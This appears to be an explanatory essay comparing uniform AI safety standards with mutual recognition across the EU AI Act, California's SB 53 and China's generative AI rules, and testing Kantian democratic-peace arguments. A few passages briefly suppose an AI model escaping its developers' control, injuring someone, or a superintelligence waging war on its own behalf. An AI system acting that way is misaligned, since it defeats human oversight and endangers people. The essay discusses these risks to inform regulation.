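# Uniform international AI safety standards versus mutual recognition of national regimes

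## What would a uniform AI standard require, and what would mutual recognition accept?

In an international framework for AI safety, states commit to one another on how they will regulate the most capable AI systems. They can build one in two basic ways. Under a uniform standard, every participating state must apply the same safety requirements. Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own rules but accepts products or test results that other states have approved under theirs. Governments have tried both designs, and mixtures of them, in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals.

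A few companies build the strongest AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers in the US and China build most of the most capable general-purpose models, while the risks are global. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability. If one state's lax rules let a dangerous frontier model out, people in other states may suffer the damage, which is called cross-border harm. So each state has reason to care about the others' rules, and to wonder whether the others will keep their promises. The main question is whether a uniform standard or mutual recognition better sustains cooperation. One argument for uniformity, which draws on the philosopher Immanuel Kant, is that states governed alike keep the peace with each other.

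A hypothetical example shows what a company would have to do under each design. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion has trained a single model using 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and wants to offer it to the public in the EU, the US and China. People will use the model as a chatbot, and other companies will build products on it through an API, an interface that lets their software call the model. The example leaves out export controls and the political obstacles to selling a frontier model in all three places.

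### Between one rulebook and none

Harmonisation means making national rules the same or closer to one another. Full harmonisation produces a uniform standard that no state may undercut or exceed. The developer then reads one rulebook, prepares one file and runs one set of tests for all three markets. If states could add their own requirements, it would have to read three rulebooks again.

A common minimum with mutual recognition is looser than a uniform standard. States all meet the minimum, may require more, and accept each other's approvals. If the EU requires more than the minimum and the US does not, a developer with US approval can sell in the EU because the EU has promised to accept that approval. The EU's extra requirements then bind only developers that seek approval in the EU. If the EU also applied them to models approved abroad, it would no longer be practicing mutual recognition,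 though the common minimum would remain.

States could also recognise each other's approvals without setting a shared minimum standard. The developer would pick one of the three regulators, satisfy it, and use that approval to enter the other two markets.

An equivalence decision is one state's own finding that another's rules achieve the same protection. It requires no treaty, and the other state need not reciprocate. For a developer, it works much like a mutual recognition agreement, but it is less secure because the state that made the finding can withdraw it, and the developer may then lose access.

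States may recognise only each other's conformity assessment, which is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a rule. Each state keeps its own rule and accepts only that a competent foreign laboratory can check a product against it, which is a much smaller concession than accepting another country's law. The developer still has to meet three sets of requirements, though one laboratory near its head office might do all the checking. Treaties of this kind are also called "mutual recognition agreements", which causes a good deal of confusion.

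Without coordination, the developer deals with three sets of rules, tests and officials, and nothing it does to satisfy one government counts toward satisfying another.

Writers on AI governance do not always keep these positions apart. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) treats harmonisation, overlap and interoperability as in effect one concept, simplifying the governance landscape. It defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and supports it partly as a way to stop firms from seeking out the most lenient regulator. That definition is adequate for a company that wants less paperwork, but a government deciding how much control to give up needs finer distinctions, because it gives up far more control under a uniform standard than under an equivalence decision it can cancel.

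### Four things that can be uniform or different

A government that regulates frontier models has to decide on a risk threshold (which models or risks count), a test method (how to check for those risks), an approval procedure (what the developer must do to enter the market), and an enforcing body (who can investigate and punish). States can share any of these and differ on the rest, so a standard can be only partly uniform.

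The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, has the same text in every member state, but its enforcement is uneven. The European Commission's AI Office is the sole enforcer for general-purpose models, while national authorities do much of the enforcement for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in sensitive decisions about people. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. Companies in the slower states are subject to the same law but, for now, are less likely to have it enforced against them.

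A uniform standard also needs someone to decide what its text means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. No court has authority over the EU, the US and China together. Their officials could therefore come to interpret the same text differently, unless the parties created a body to settle disputes.

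### What the EU requires

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, the European Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this class, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide to put a model in the class, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. The model in the example used 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the threshold.

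Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 53*. A model with systemic risk brings four further duties, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55*. The provider must:

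- evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These articles do not require a provider to get permission before release. A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a harmonised European standard. Following the standard creates a presumption that the provider conforms. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

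The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, demand corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so the maximum fine for the developer in the example is €300 million. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU set up a team of 38 people for the work.

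Enforcement so far has consisted of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents such providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. It also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. If they are right, another state that accepted the EU's assessment of a model would largely be relying on the developer's own claims.

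### What California requires

The US has no comparable federal law. As of 4 December 2026, the publication Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of them enacted. The main binding rules in the example therefore come from a state law, California's SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Brookings calls it the first enforceable framework in the US for the most advanced AI systems.

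The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The fullest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company of that size with a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations would have to meet all the obligations in Article 55 of the EU AI Act but would have none under the California bill for that model.

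The developer in the example exceeds both thresholds, so it must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it sets risk thresholds, tests for them, uses outside evaluators and secures the model, and it must comply with that framework. By the day of release, it must publish a transparency report with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from its internal use of the model, by default every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

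Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own test method and the state holds it to that choice. Critics also want developers to have a duty regarding the outcome. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with the version of New York's RAISE Act passed by the state legislature, which required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

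In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident in which a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, by helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Neither this term nor "critical safety incident" has a direct counterpart in EU law, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that Schwab and colleagues cite. SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. For a developer's own reports, a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, but in the whistleblower chapter, property damage is enough. Such differences within a single statute suggest that negotiators from three governments will need time to agree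 on a common definition.

### What China requires

China bases its security assessment and algorithm filing requirements for generative AI on a service's possible influence on the public, not on the computing power used to train the model. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which several ministries issued in July 2023, cover services for the public within China and exclude research and business uses that do not reach the public. Under Article 17, in the translation on the legal database CYRILLA, a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

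An early technical document for the filing procedure, available in AGORA as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, told providers to submit an assessment report with their filing. It listed 29 types of risk, mainly "illegal and unhealthy information".

Filing has become routine in China, where 1,245 generative AI services had completed it by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in September and October, according to the internet regulator (国家网信办) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered with the regulator's local offices, a shorter route for applications that only call a model already on file. Once live, these applications must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Foreign companies can also complete filing. Apple's generative AI service did so in November 2026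 for use on tablets and laptops, according to a headline that accompanies the Yicai (第一财经) news item *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

The developer in the example would therefore have to assess its chatbot against the Chinese risk list and file before it has a number to cite. The companies that build on its API would then register locally. Inside China, one approval already covers many products, which is a form of recognition within a single legal system.

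| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 training operations | 10^26 training operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Service to the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Test method | Standardised protocols and adversarial testing; code of practice or another adequate means | The developer's own published framework | Security assessment, chiefly of content |
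| Approval procedure | None before release | None; report due by the day of release | Filing with the regulator; local registration for products built on a filed model |
| Enforcing body | The Commission's AI Office | California's Attorney General | The internet regulator and its local offices |

### How much the differences cost

The three sets of rules differ in every row of the table, but the developer can probably comply with all of them using one model. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI compliance is divisible. When the EU passed its data-protection law, firms had to rebuild their databases, and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI company can use the same trained model everywhere and vary the documentation, giving European customers the full file and others the legal minimum. Running two tiers is cheap because the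 company has already paid to build the model.

Iradukunda (2025), whom they cite on the other side, points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice operate on the model itself. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so a developer that has signed the code will tend to apply the European safety measures everywhere. Both arguments seem right, but about different duties. A copyright summary is only paperwork, whereas training a model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon changes the model, and that change may remain when the model is sold in other markets. If the duties that matter most for cross-border harm require changing the model, one strict market can protect people elsewhere without a treaty, as long as the developer wants to sell in that market and does not find it worthwhile to make a second version.

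Other jurisdictions have less law to reconcile than the number of documents suggests. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. In most of these jurisdictions, a uniform standard would create new duties, while mutual recognition would mean accepting foreign approvals with no domestic approval to offer in return.

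### Two recognition clauses already in law

Both the EU and California have written a form of recognition into their statutes. Neither clause reaches as far as it first appears to.

Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems need a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. The European Commission's text of *Article 39* says that a conformity assessment body in a non-EU country may also do this work if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. The body must either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

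In Article 39, "equivalent" describes the laboratory. A testing company in Boston or Shanghai that qualified under the article would check products against the EU's requirements, so the EU would be recognizing only test results. Recital 127, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, links this kind of recognition to the EU's commitments under World Trade Organization rules on technical barriers to trade (copy accompanying Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*). Under the same recital, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with third countries (copy on Springlex).

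Article 39 would not help the developer with its frontier model, because it belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, which provides for no certification by notified bodies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments has also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

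California's clause comes closer to an equivalence decision. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical safety incidents if it aims at catastrophic risk and its requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then complies with California's incident-reporting section as long as it meets the federal one, even if the federal rule doesn't require a report to California. The state must cancel the designation if the conditions no longer hold, and a developer that breaks the designated federal rule also violates SB 53.

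California can therefore adopt another government's requirement and still punish violations itself. It could do so before Congress acts, since a federal guidance document would be enough. But the clause covers only incident reports, so developers must still publish a framework and a transparency report. It also covers only US federal rules, so a report to the AI Office in Brussels does not count, however strict the European requirement is. If a developer's model escapes its control and injures someone, and the event also meets the EU's definition of a serious incident, the developer must file separate reports in Brussels and California.

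### The same release under each design

A uniform standard would give the developer a single list of duties, but the three governments would first have to write it. The compute threshold is probably the easiest item, since they could settle on a number, and the list of risks is much harder. If the standard includes everything any of the three now cares about, a company in California has to test for content that Chinese authorities consider illegal, and a Chinese company needs a European copyright policy. If it includes only what all three already require developers to test for, it may contain very little. A workable version would more likely cover a few dangers that each government fears for its own reasons, such as help with biological weapons, and leave the rest to national law. The developer would then have one common test on those dangers, plus three smaller national files.

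Mutual recognition has a more basic problem under today's rules. It works by accepting approvals, and two of the three governments do not issue any for frontier models. California receives a report, and the EU expects the provider to comply and may investigate later. Only China has a procedure that ends with the service on an official list. If the EU accepted compliance with SB 53 as sufficient, a developer could enter Europe based on tests it had designed itself, and the standardised evaluations of Article 55 would no longer apply. If California accepted a Chinese filing, it would be treating a finding about content as a finding about weapons and loss of control. China would have to admit a chatbot that nobody had checked for the content its filing system is meant to catch. None of the three seems likely to agree to this.

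Recognition looks more plausible for part of the file. Suppose all three governments wanted to know whether the model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and one competent body ran the test. The other two governments could accept the result and still decide for themselves how much risk to allow. The developer would go through one expensive evaluation instead of three. Whether such results are comparable across countries is an open technical question. Both designs depend on the answer, because a uniform standard also needs its test results to mean the same thing in every country.

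EU officials renewed their push for a global AI pact in November 2026, according to Uuk, and several other proposals are circulating. These proposals can be compared by which of the four parts they would make common and whether they would let a state withdraw its consent.

### Two meanings of "regime"

The word "regime" has two senses in this debate. A regulatory regime is a state's AI rules and the bodies that enforce them. A political regime is a state's form of government, such as democracy or autocracy. States with the same form of government can have different AI rules. The EU's member states and the US are all democracies, but their AI rules differ in every row of the table above. A democracy and an autocracy could also, in principle, sign the same AI standard without changing their forms of government.

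The argument from Kant switches between the two senses of "regime". His claim was about political regimes, meaning how a state is constituted and who decides whether it goes to war. Anyone who uses it to support a uniform AI standard has to explain why it also applies to regulatory regimes.

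## What did Kant argue about like constitutions and peace?

Immanuel Kant wrote *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) in the form of a treaty. Six "preliminary articles" list practices that states should give up, such as making peace while secretly planning the next war. Three "definitive articles" set out what a lasting peace requires. Every state should have a republican constitution, free states should join in a federation, and a foreigner who arrives peacefully should have the right not to be treated with hostility. Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, stresses that Kant thought states could meet these three requirements only together. The argument for uniform AI rules draws on the first requirement, that every state be a republic.

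### Why republics would hesitate to fight

Kant favoured republics because their citizens must agree before the state goes to war. The citizens know that they will have to fight, pay for the war themselves, repair the damage and carry a debt that further wars will keep them from paying off, so they will be very cautious. Under a despot, the subjects have no say. The ruler owns the state instead of belonging to it, and he gives up none of his dinners, hunts or country houses when he goes to war. He can start one for trivial reasons, "as though it were a pleasure party" in Jonathan Bennett's modernised English, and leave his diplomats to find a justification.

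This works only if the people who would suffer from a war can refuse it and expect to suffer from it. Caranti points out in *The Kantian Federation* that professional armies weaken that expectation, because citizens who have hired others to fight may find a war worthwhile. Kant wanted standing armies eventually abolished, but for other reasons, chiefly that they provoke arms races.

Kleingeld lists further ways in which the mechanism can fail. The citizens of a very powerful state may expect to win with little hardship. Citizens' representatives may come from a different social class than the soldiers. Leaders can also win voters over with rhetoric or distorted information. None of these failures depends on how the enemy is governed. She also suggests one that does, which is not part of Kant's argument: democracies may more easily see a non-democracy as a threat or an outrage.

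### What "republican" meant

Kant classified states by who holds sovereign power and how they use it. Sovereign power can belong to a single person (autocracy), a nobility (aristocracy) or the whole people (democracy). A government is republican if the executive is separate from the legislature, and despotic if the same person or group makes the laws and carries them out. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), counts six combinations, including a republican monarchy and a despotic democracy.

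Kant held that democracy in the strict sense is always despotic. If the whole people both makes the law and applies it to individuals, a majority can decide against a person who disagrees while claiming to act for all. Fang argues that Kant meant only the ancient kind of democracy, which had no separation of powers, and cites a draft in which Kant allows for a democratic constitution within a representative system. On that reading, a modern representative democracy can be a republic in Kant's sense. This is why political scientists who study the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other, trace the idea to Kant.

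Kant's account still has a gap. If a king makes the laws and leaves their execution to independent ministers, his state separates powers, but he may be able to declare war without asking anyone who would have to fight in it. The argument about peace needs the citizens' actual consent, which is a stronger condition. Kant came closer to requiring this two years later in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where, as Fang notes, a true republic represents the people through their deputies.

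### Consent or likeness?

Kant's mechanism works separately inside each state. A republic's citizens weigh the harm a war would do them before agreeing to it, whether or not their neighbour has the same constitution. Sharing a constitution does not make two despotisms more peaceful, because neither ruler needs the citizens' consent to go to war.

Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Say that in any given decade a despot has a 10% chance of attacking a particular neighbour and a republic has a 2% chance, and that the two neighbours decide independently. Then:

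- Two despotisms have a 19% chance of war (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).
- A despotism and a republic have a chance of about 12% (1 − 0.9 × 0.98).
- Two republics have a chance of about 4% (1 − 0.98 × 0.98).

If the republic in the mixed pair copies its neighbour's despotic constitution, the two states become more alike, but the risk of war rises from 12% to 19%. The order of the three results stays the same for any numbers, as long as republics attack less often than despotisms. The two republics can also differ in other ways without changing the result, for example if one has a king and the other a president.

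By this mechanism, republics should be slower to fight any state, including despotisms. Kleingeld considers this too strong and thinks the record supports only the narrower claim that democracies are slower to fight each other. Whether their form of government causes this is disputed. The narrower claim looks more like an argument for uniformity because it concerns pairs of similar states. But it needs an explanation beyond Kant's, since fear of the hardships of war should restrain citizens whoever the enemy is. Kleingeld also notes that the narrower claim could hold even if democracies jointly subjugated everyone else.

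The summary "uniform regimes secure peace" has some basis in Kant's text. He wanted every state to be republican, and he hoped that one powerful republic would become a centre that others could join. He comes closest to arguing that likeness itself brings peace when he predicts that people's principles will grow more alike as civilisation advances, and that this will finally lead to peaceful agreement.

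Still, the summary leaves out Kant's reason for wanting republics. It also overstates the result, because he said that war would remain a constant danger even within his federation. It would be more accurate to say that peace becomes more likely as more states need the consent of the people who would suffer in a war.

### Kant's limits on making states alike

Kant wanted all states to become republics but opposed forcing them to. He wrote in his fifth preliminary article, "No state shall forcibly interfere in the constitution and government of another state". It is one of three preliminary articles that he wanted states to obey at once, whatever the circumstances. He argued that a badly governed neighbour may set a bad example, but that this does no injury and can serve as a warning. He made an exception for a state that has split into two warring parts, because it then has no constitution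 left to respect. Caranti reads the article as ruling out any crusade by "virtuous" states against despotic ones.

In an appendix, Kant added that a state need not give up even a despotic constitution as long as other states might swallow it up. Kleingeld suggests that France may have influenced Kant's later thinking. The new French republic imposed its republican order on neighbouring states, and many of the people it "liberated" resisted.

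This article forbids only forcible interference with another state's constitution, which limits its relevance to AI policy. If the EU refuses to admit a frontier model that breaks EU rules, it does not interfere with any state's constitution, so the developer's home state has no ground for complaint in Kant's text.

Kant also thought that trade would bring peace between states that remain different. He believed the "spirit of commerce" would sooner or later take hold of every nation and could not coexist with war. This passage is probably the most useful one for a defender of mutual recognition, which lets states trade without first becoming alike. Kleingeld finds Kant too optimistic here, since states also fight over markets and raw materials, and some earn a lot from selling weapons.

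### A league or a world republic?

The second definitive article bases international law on a federation of free states. Kant describes a league that exists to keep the peace and cannot coerce its members. But a few paragraphs later, he writes that reason requires states, like individuals before them, to give up their lawless freedom and submit to common public laws in a growing state of peoples. Since states do not want this, he argues, they must settle for the "negative surrogate" of a league.

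Scholars have argued over this passage ever since. Kleingeld reports that they usually think Kant settled for the league. Many who hold this view accuse him of contradicting himself, because he attacked other writers for weakening moral demands to fit what seems realistic. A small minority think he really wanted a federal state with coercive powers.

Kleingeld herself holds that the league is a first step and the world federation remains the goal. She argues that people without a government have no law at all, so even an imperfect state is an improvement, and others may force them into it. But a state already has a legal order, and forcing it into a federation would override its citizens, who are supposed to make their laws together. She extends this to despotisms, whose people may want to be rid of the despot without wanting to join a federation. Forcing them to join, she says, would be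 like a government freeing a woman from an abusive husband and then assigning her a better one.

Capps and Rivers (2011), in *Kant's Concept of International Law*, disagree and read the key sentence about coercing states differently. They argue that Kant's law of nations, properly understood, describes "a loose and noncoercive confederation of republican states", which can have law among them without a global state above them. But it can take this form only as the members become republics. Kleingeld holds that Kant set no order in which states must meet his three conditions, which would let a league begin while some members are still despotic. This disagreement matters for a framework meant to include both the US and China. If Capps and Rivers are right, a loose arrangement suits states that are already republics, and Kant gives little reason to hope that it will work with other states.

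Caranti also defends the voluntary league, for a different reason. A state can hand some of its powers to an international body, but if it gives up the decision to use force, it is no longer sovereign. The league would still give states a permanent place to bring their disputes before something like an independent third party.

In all three interpretations, states join by consent, which allows either design for AI. A group of states could freely adopt one safety code or agree to accept each other's approvals. If Kleingeld is right, Kant's approach also suggests that states start with a loose arrangement they can all accept and bind themselves more closely later.

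### The danger of a world state

Kant also wrote that many separate states are better than one power that outgrows and absorbs the others, because laws lose their force as a government's range expands. The single power's rule would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He thought nature prevents this by keeping peoples apart through differences of language and religion. He admitted that these differences also produce hatred and excuses for war. But he expected separate peoples to eventually reach a peace based on lively competition, rather than the exhaustion that keeps the peace under despotism.

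Kleingeld thinks Kant was objecting to a single superpower that absorbs the other states, and sees no objection to a federation that states join voluntarily. Fang thinks Kant's worry covers any single world state, however it came about, for two reasons. Its decisions would be so remote from ordinary life that few people would follow or criticise them, and Kant relied on public criticism to restrain rulers. It would also have no rivals, and Kant believed that rulers allow their subjects some freedom partly because free people produce the wealth a state needs to hold its own against its neighbours. Kant's text partly supports both readings. He does write of one power overgrowing the others, as Kleingeld says, but he objects to its size, and a voluntary world state would be just as large.

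An AI safety standard would be much more limited than a world state, because it would cover one technology and leave governments their armies, taxes and courts. Fang's two reasons still apply to it in weaker form. Few citizens would follow the work of a global committee on model evaluations. And if every country used the same test and it missed some danger, no country would have a different test that might catch it. A common minimum that states may exceed avoids part of this problem.

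### From constitutions to AI standards

The argument from Kant to a uniform AI standard is easier to check when its steps are written out:

1. War is less likely between states that have the same form of government.
2. It is less likely because the states are alike.
3. AI safety rules resemble forms of government in whatever respect makes likeness peaceful.
4. So states with the same AI safety rules are less likely to come into conflict over AI or to break their promises about it.
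5. A uniform standard makes the rules alike, while mutual recognition leaves them different.
6. So a uniform standard sustains cooperation better than mutual recognition does.

Kant would accept the first premise only for republics, and he does not hold the second. Someone could instead defend both using the modern evidence about democracies, but the third premise would still be a problem.

A constitution settles who makes a country's decisions, and a safety code is one of those decisions. Kant thought that needing citizens' consent would restrain governments from going to war, but a dictator who adopts the same limit on dangerous models as a democracy can still go to war without that consent. And nobody expects the EU and the US to go to war over the differences between their AI rules.

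Kant's theory may even count against relying on a shared text. In Fang's account, laws under a despotism lack "formal certainty" because whoever carries them out can also change or abolish them at any time. Two states could then sign the same code, and it would bind one government much more tightly than the other. An advocate of uniformity who accepted this would have to ask for similar political regimes, which is far more than any AI treaty could demand.

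What Kant did say can support a better argument. People are less likely to accept a risk if they would suffer the harm and can refuse the risk. Lax AI rules put people at risk, so governments will probably choose such rules less often if those people can refuse them.

This argument seems sound, but cross-border harm limits it. *Global, selective, or both?* (2026), a paper on cooperation in AI governance, describes how countries may neglect AI safety in the hope that their own companies will thrive. The home country then gets the jobs and tax revenue, while part of the damage may fall on foreigners, who have no vote there. Even a democracy is in something like the position of Kant's despot toward those foreigners. It is not quite as free as he is, because a biological weapon made with a model's help could also kill people at home.

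The repaired argument does not clearly favour either design. Under a uniform standard, a government agrees to a text it has read but may later be unable to tighten the rules if its citizens want more protection. Under mutual recognition, it keeps its own rules but agrees to accept approvals that foreign officials have not yet given. An equivalence decision fits Kant's idea of consent somewhat better than either, because the state that made it can withdraw it.

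### A Kantian treaty on AI

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, apply Kant's idea directly to AI. They worry that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, could arrive while war is still normal. A state might use the superintelligence to dominate other states, or the superintelligence might wage war on its own behalf. They propose a treaty in which states promise not to declare or wage war on each other, with complaints going to the United Nations. It would take effect once 40 states had ratified it. A separate convention would ban states from developing or keeping AI cyberweapons and weapons based on human-level or superhuman AI. This ban would be a narrow uniform standard, since it would apply the same prohibition to everyone but would not regulate how states approve civilian models.

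Carayannis and Draper adopt Kant's concept of "perpetual peace", which they say is founded on cosmopolitanism and "a democratic state of states". Draper (2020), an earlier draft under the same title, contrasts perpetual peace with a temporary peace that only interrupts war. The description fits Kant loosely, since he called for republics and, on Kleingeld's reading, a state of states is at most his distant goal. Carayannis and Draper's own proposal is closer to Kant's league, a voluntary agreement among states that remain sovereign.

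Carayannis and Draper leave out Kant's first definitive article, however, which calls for every state to be a republic. Their treaty is open to other kinds of government, and they expect authoritarian states to support it for their own reasons. This means they cannot rely on citizens to refuse a war, so they need something else to make governments keep their word. They draw on Mantilla's archival study of why Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which found that officials weighed their own interests but also cared how other countries would see them. British officials, for example, wanted to lead as "a civilized state". Carayannis and Draper expect similar pressure to work on states that sign their treaty, and possibly on a superintelligence too.

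The evidence for so large a claim is thin. Mantilla studied two democracies, mainly to learn why they joined. The suggestion that a superintelligence would care about its standing among nations is speculation. Carayannis and Draper have better evidence in the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. By their count, each treaty has more than 180 members, and they describe violations as rare. The members include both democracies and dictatorships, so states clearly don't need to share a form of government to sign a common rule. Concern for reputation does give states some reason to prefer a single text, because a government that breaks a rule everyone has signed is easy to shame. But a mutual recognition agreement also has terms, and other states can shame a government for breaking those.

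## Does having the same kind of government cause peace?

Kant expected republics to avoid war because the citizens who would suffer from it could refuse. In 1983, the political scientist Michael Doyle revived the argument and pointed out that liberal states had fought many wars but almost none against each other. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many datasets but still disagree about its cause. The Kantian case for uniform AI rules depends on that cause, because if states that already get along merely tend to have similar governments, making other states more alike would not make them friendlier.

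### Counting conflicts between pairs of states

Most of the evidence comes from studies of dyads, or pairs of states. Researchers list every pair for every year and record whether the two states had a militarised dispute or a war. In a militarised dispute, at least one state threatens, displays or uses force. A war usually means at least 1,000 battle deaths. The researchers then compare pairs of democracies with all other pairs. Bruce Russett and John Oneal did much to make this design standard in the 1990s. They scored each state on a scale from autocracy to democracy and classed each pair by its less democratic member, because they assumed that state was more likely to start a fight. After adjusting for distance, alliances, relative power and trade, they found that democratic pairs still had fewer disputes.

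Conflict between any two given states is rare. *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict* (Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues, 2017) uses almost a million observations from 1951 to 2006, counting each pair of states twice so that either could be the one that started a crisis. A state started a crisis in about four of every 10,000 observations. The figure was three for democracies and five for autocracies, but also three for mixed regimes that leaned towards autocracy. These averages cover every possible opponent, so they don't test the democratic peace, which is the claim that democracies rarely fight each other.

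The gap is larger when researchers compare types of country pairs. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (Imai and Lo, 2021) used data on about 387,000 dyad-years (one pair in one year) from 1950 to 1992. Pairs with at least one non-democracy had militarised disputes about two and a half times as often as democratic pairs. For wars, the ratio was 47.8 with one measure of democracy and infinite with another, because under that measure no two democracies went to war.

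Such numbers depend on what researchers count. Chan (2009), in *The democratic peace proposition*, points out that most of the states researchers class as democracies before 1914 did not let women vote. Researchers leave out the colonial wars of Britain and France because the opponents were not diplomatically recognized as states. When a large country quickly overwhelms a small one, such as Grenada, too few people die for the fighting to count as a war. These choices make democracies look more peaceful in general than they were. They have less effect on the narrower claim about democracies fighting each other, since few of the excluded opponents were democracies.

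### Shared enemies

A confounder is a third factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and can make them correlate. The Cold War is an obvious candidate because the Soviet threat gave democracies a reason to stand together, and American protection may also have helped some of them stay democratic.

Farber and Gowa (1995), in *Common Interests or Common Polities*, found that democratic pairs went to war at the same rate as other pairs before 1914 and between the World Wars. Before 1914, democratic pairs also had more of the serious disputes that stop short of war. In the published version, Farber and Gowa concluded that violent disputes between democracies were relatively rare only during the Cold War. Gowa (2000), in *Ballots and Bullets*, argued that there was no reason to expect this pattern to survive the Cold War's end.

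Among defenders of the democratic peace, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett retested a later set of challenges with corrected data in *The Democratic Peace* and found that democratic pairs became more peaceful as democracies spread after 1816. That is hard to reconcile with a peace confined to one period, although the Cold War years, when there were many democracies, may account for part of the trend. Goldsmith and colleagues also report strong support for the democratic peace in data extending fifteen years past the end of the Cold War.

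Farber and Gowa's own explanation also has a weak point, because alliances, their measure of common interests, fitted the pattern of disputes in only two of their three periods. Democracies may also form alliances because they trust each other. If so, alliances are one way democracy leads to peace, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect under study.

The Cold War also doesn't explain why the gap in dispute rates between pairs of democracies and other pairs of countries shrank before it ended. In the data that Imai and Lo split by decade, other pairs had disputes 9.6 times as often as pairs of democracies in the 1960s, but only 1.4 times as often in the 1980s, even though democracies had the same main enemy in both decades.

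The finding about the years before 1914 is harder to answer. Defenders can say that few states then were democracies by modern standards, but setting those cases aside leaves them little evidence from before 1945.

### Rich countries and great powers

Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that capitalism explains the peace between democracies. Rich countries gain little by seizing land, and countries with open capital markets can show they are serious without fighting, by doing things that frighten investors. States with similar interests also have less to quarrel about. When Gartzke added measures of these factors to a statistical model, democracy in both countries no longer had a clear association with peace.

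Open markets raise the same problem as alliances. If democratic governments are more likely to open their markets, that openness may be one of the ways democracy produces peace. Chan adds that democracies also tend to be richer, trade more and belong to more international organisations, so it is hard to separate these influences with statistical models.
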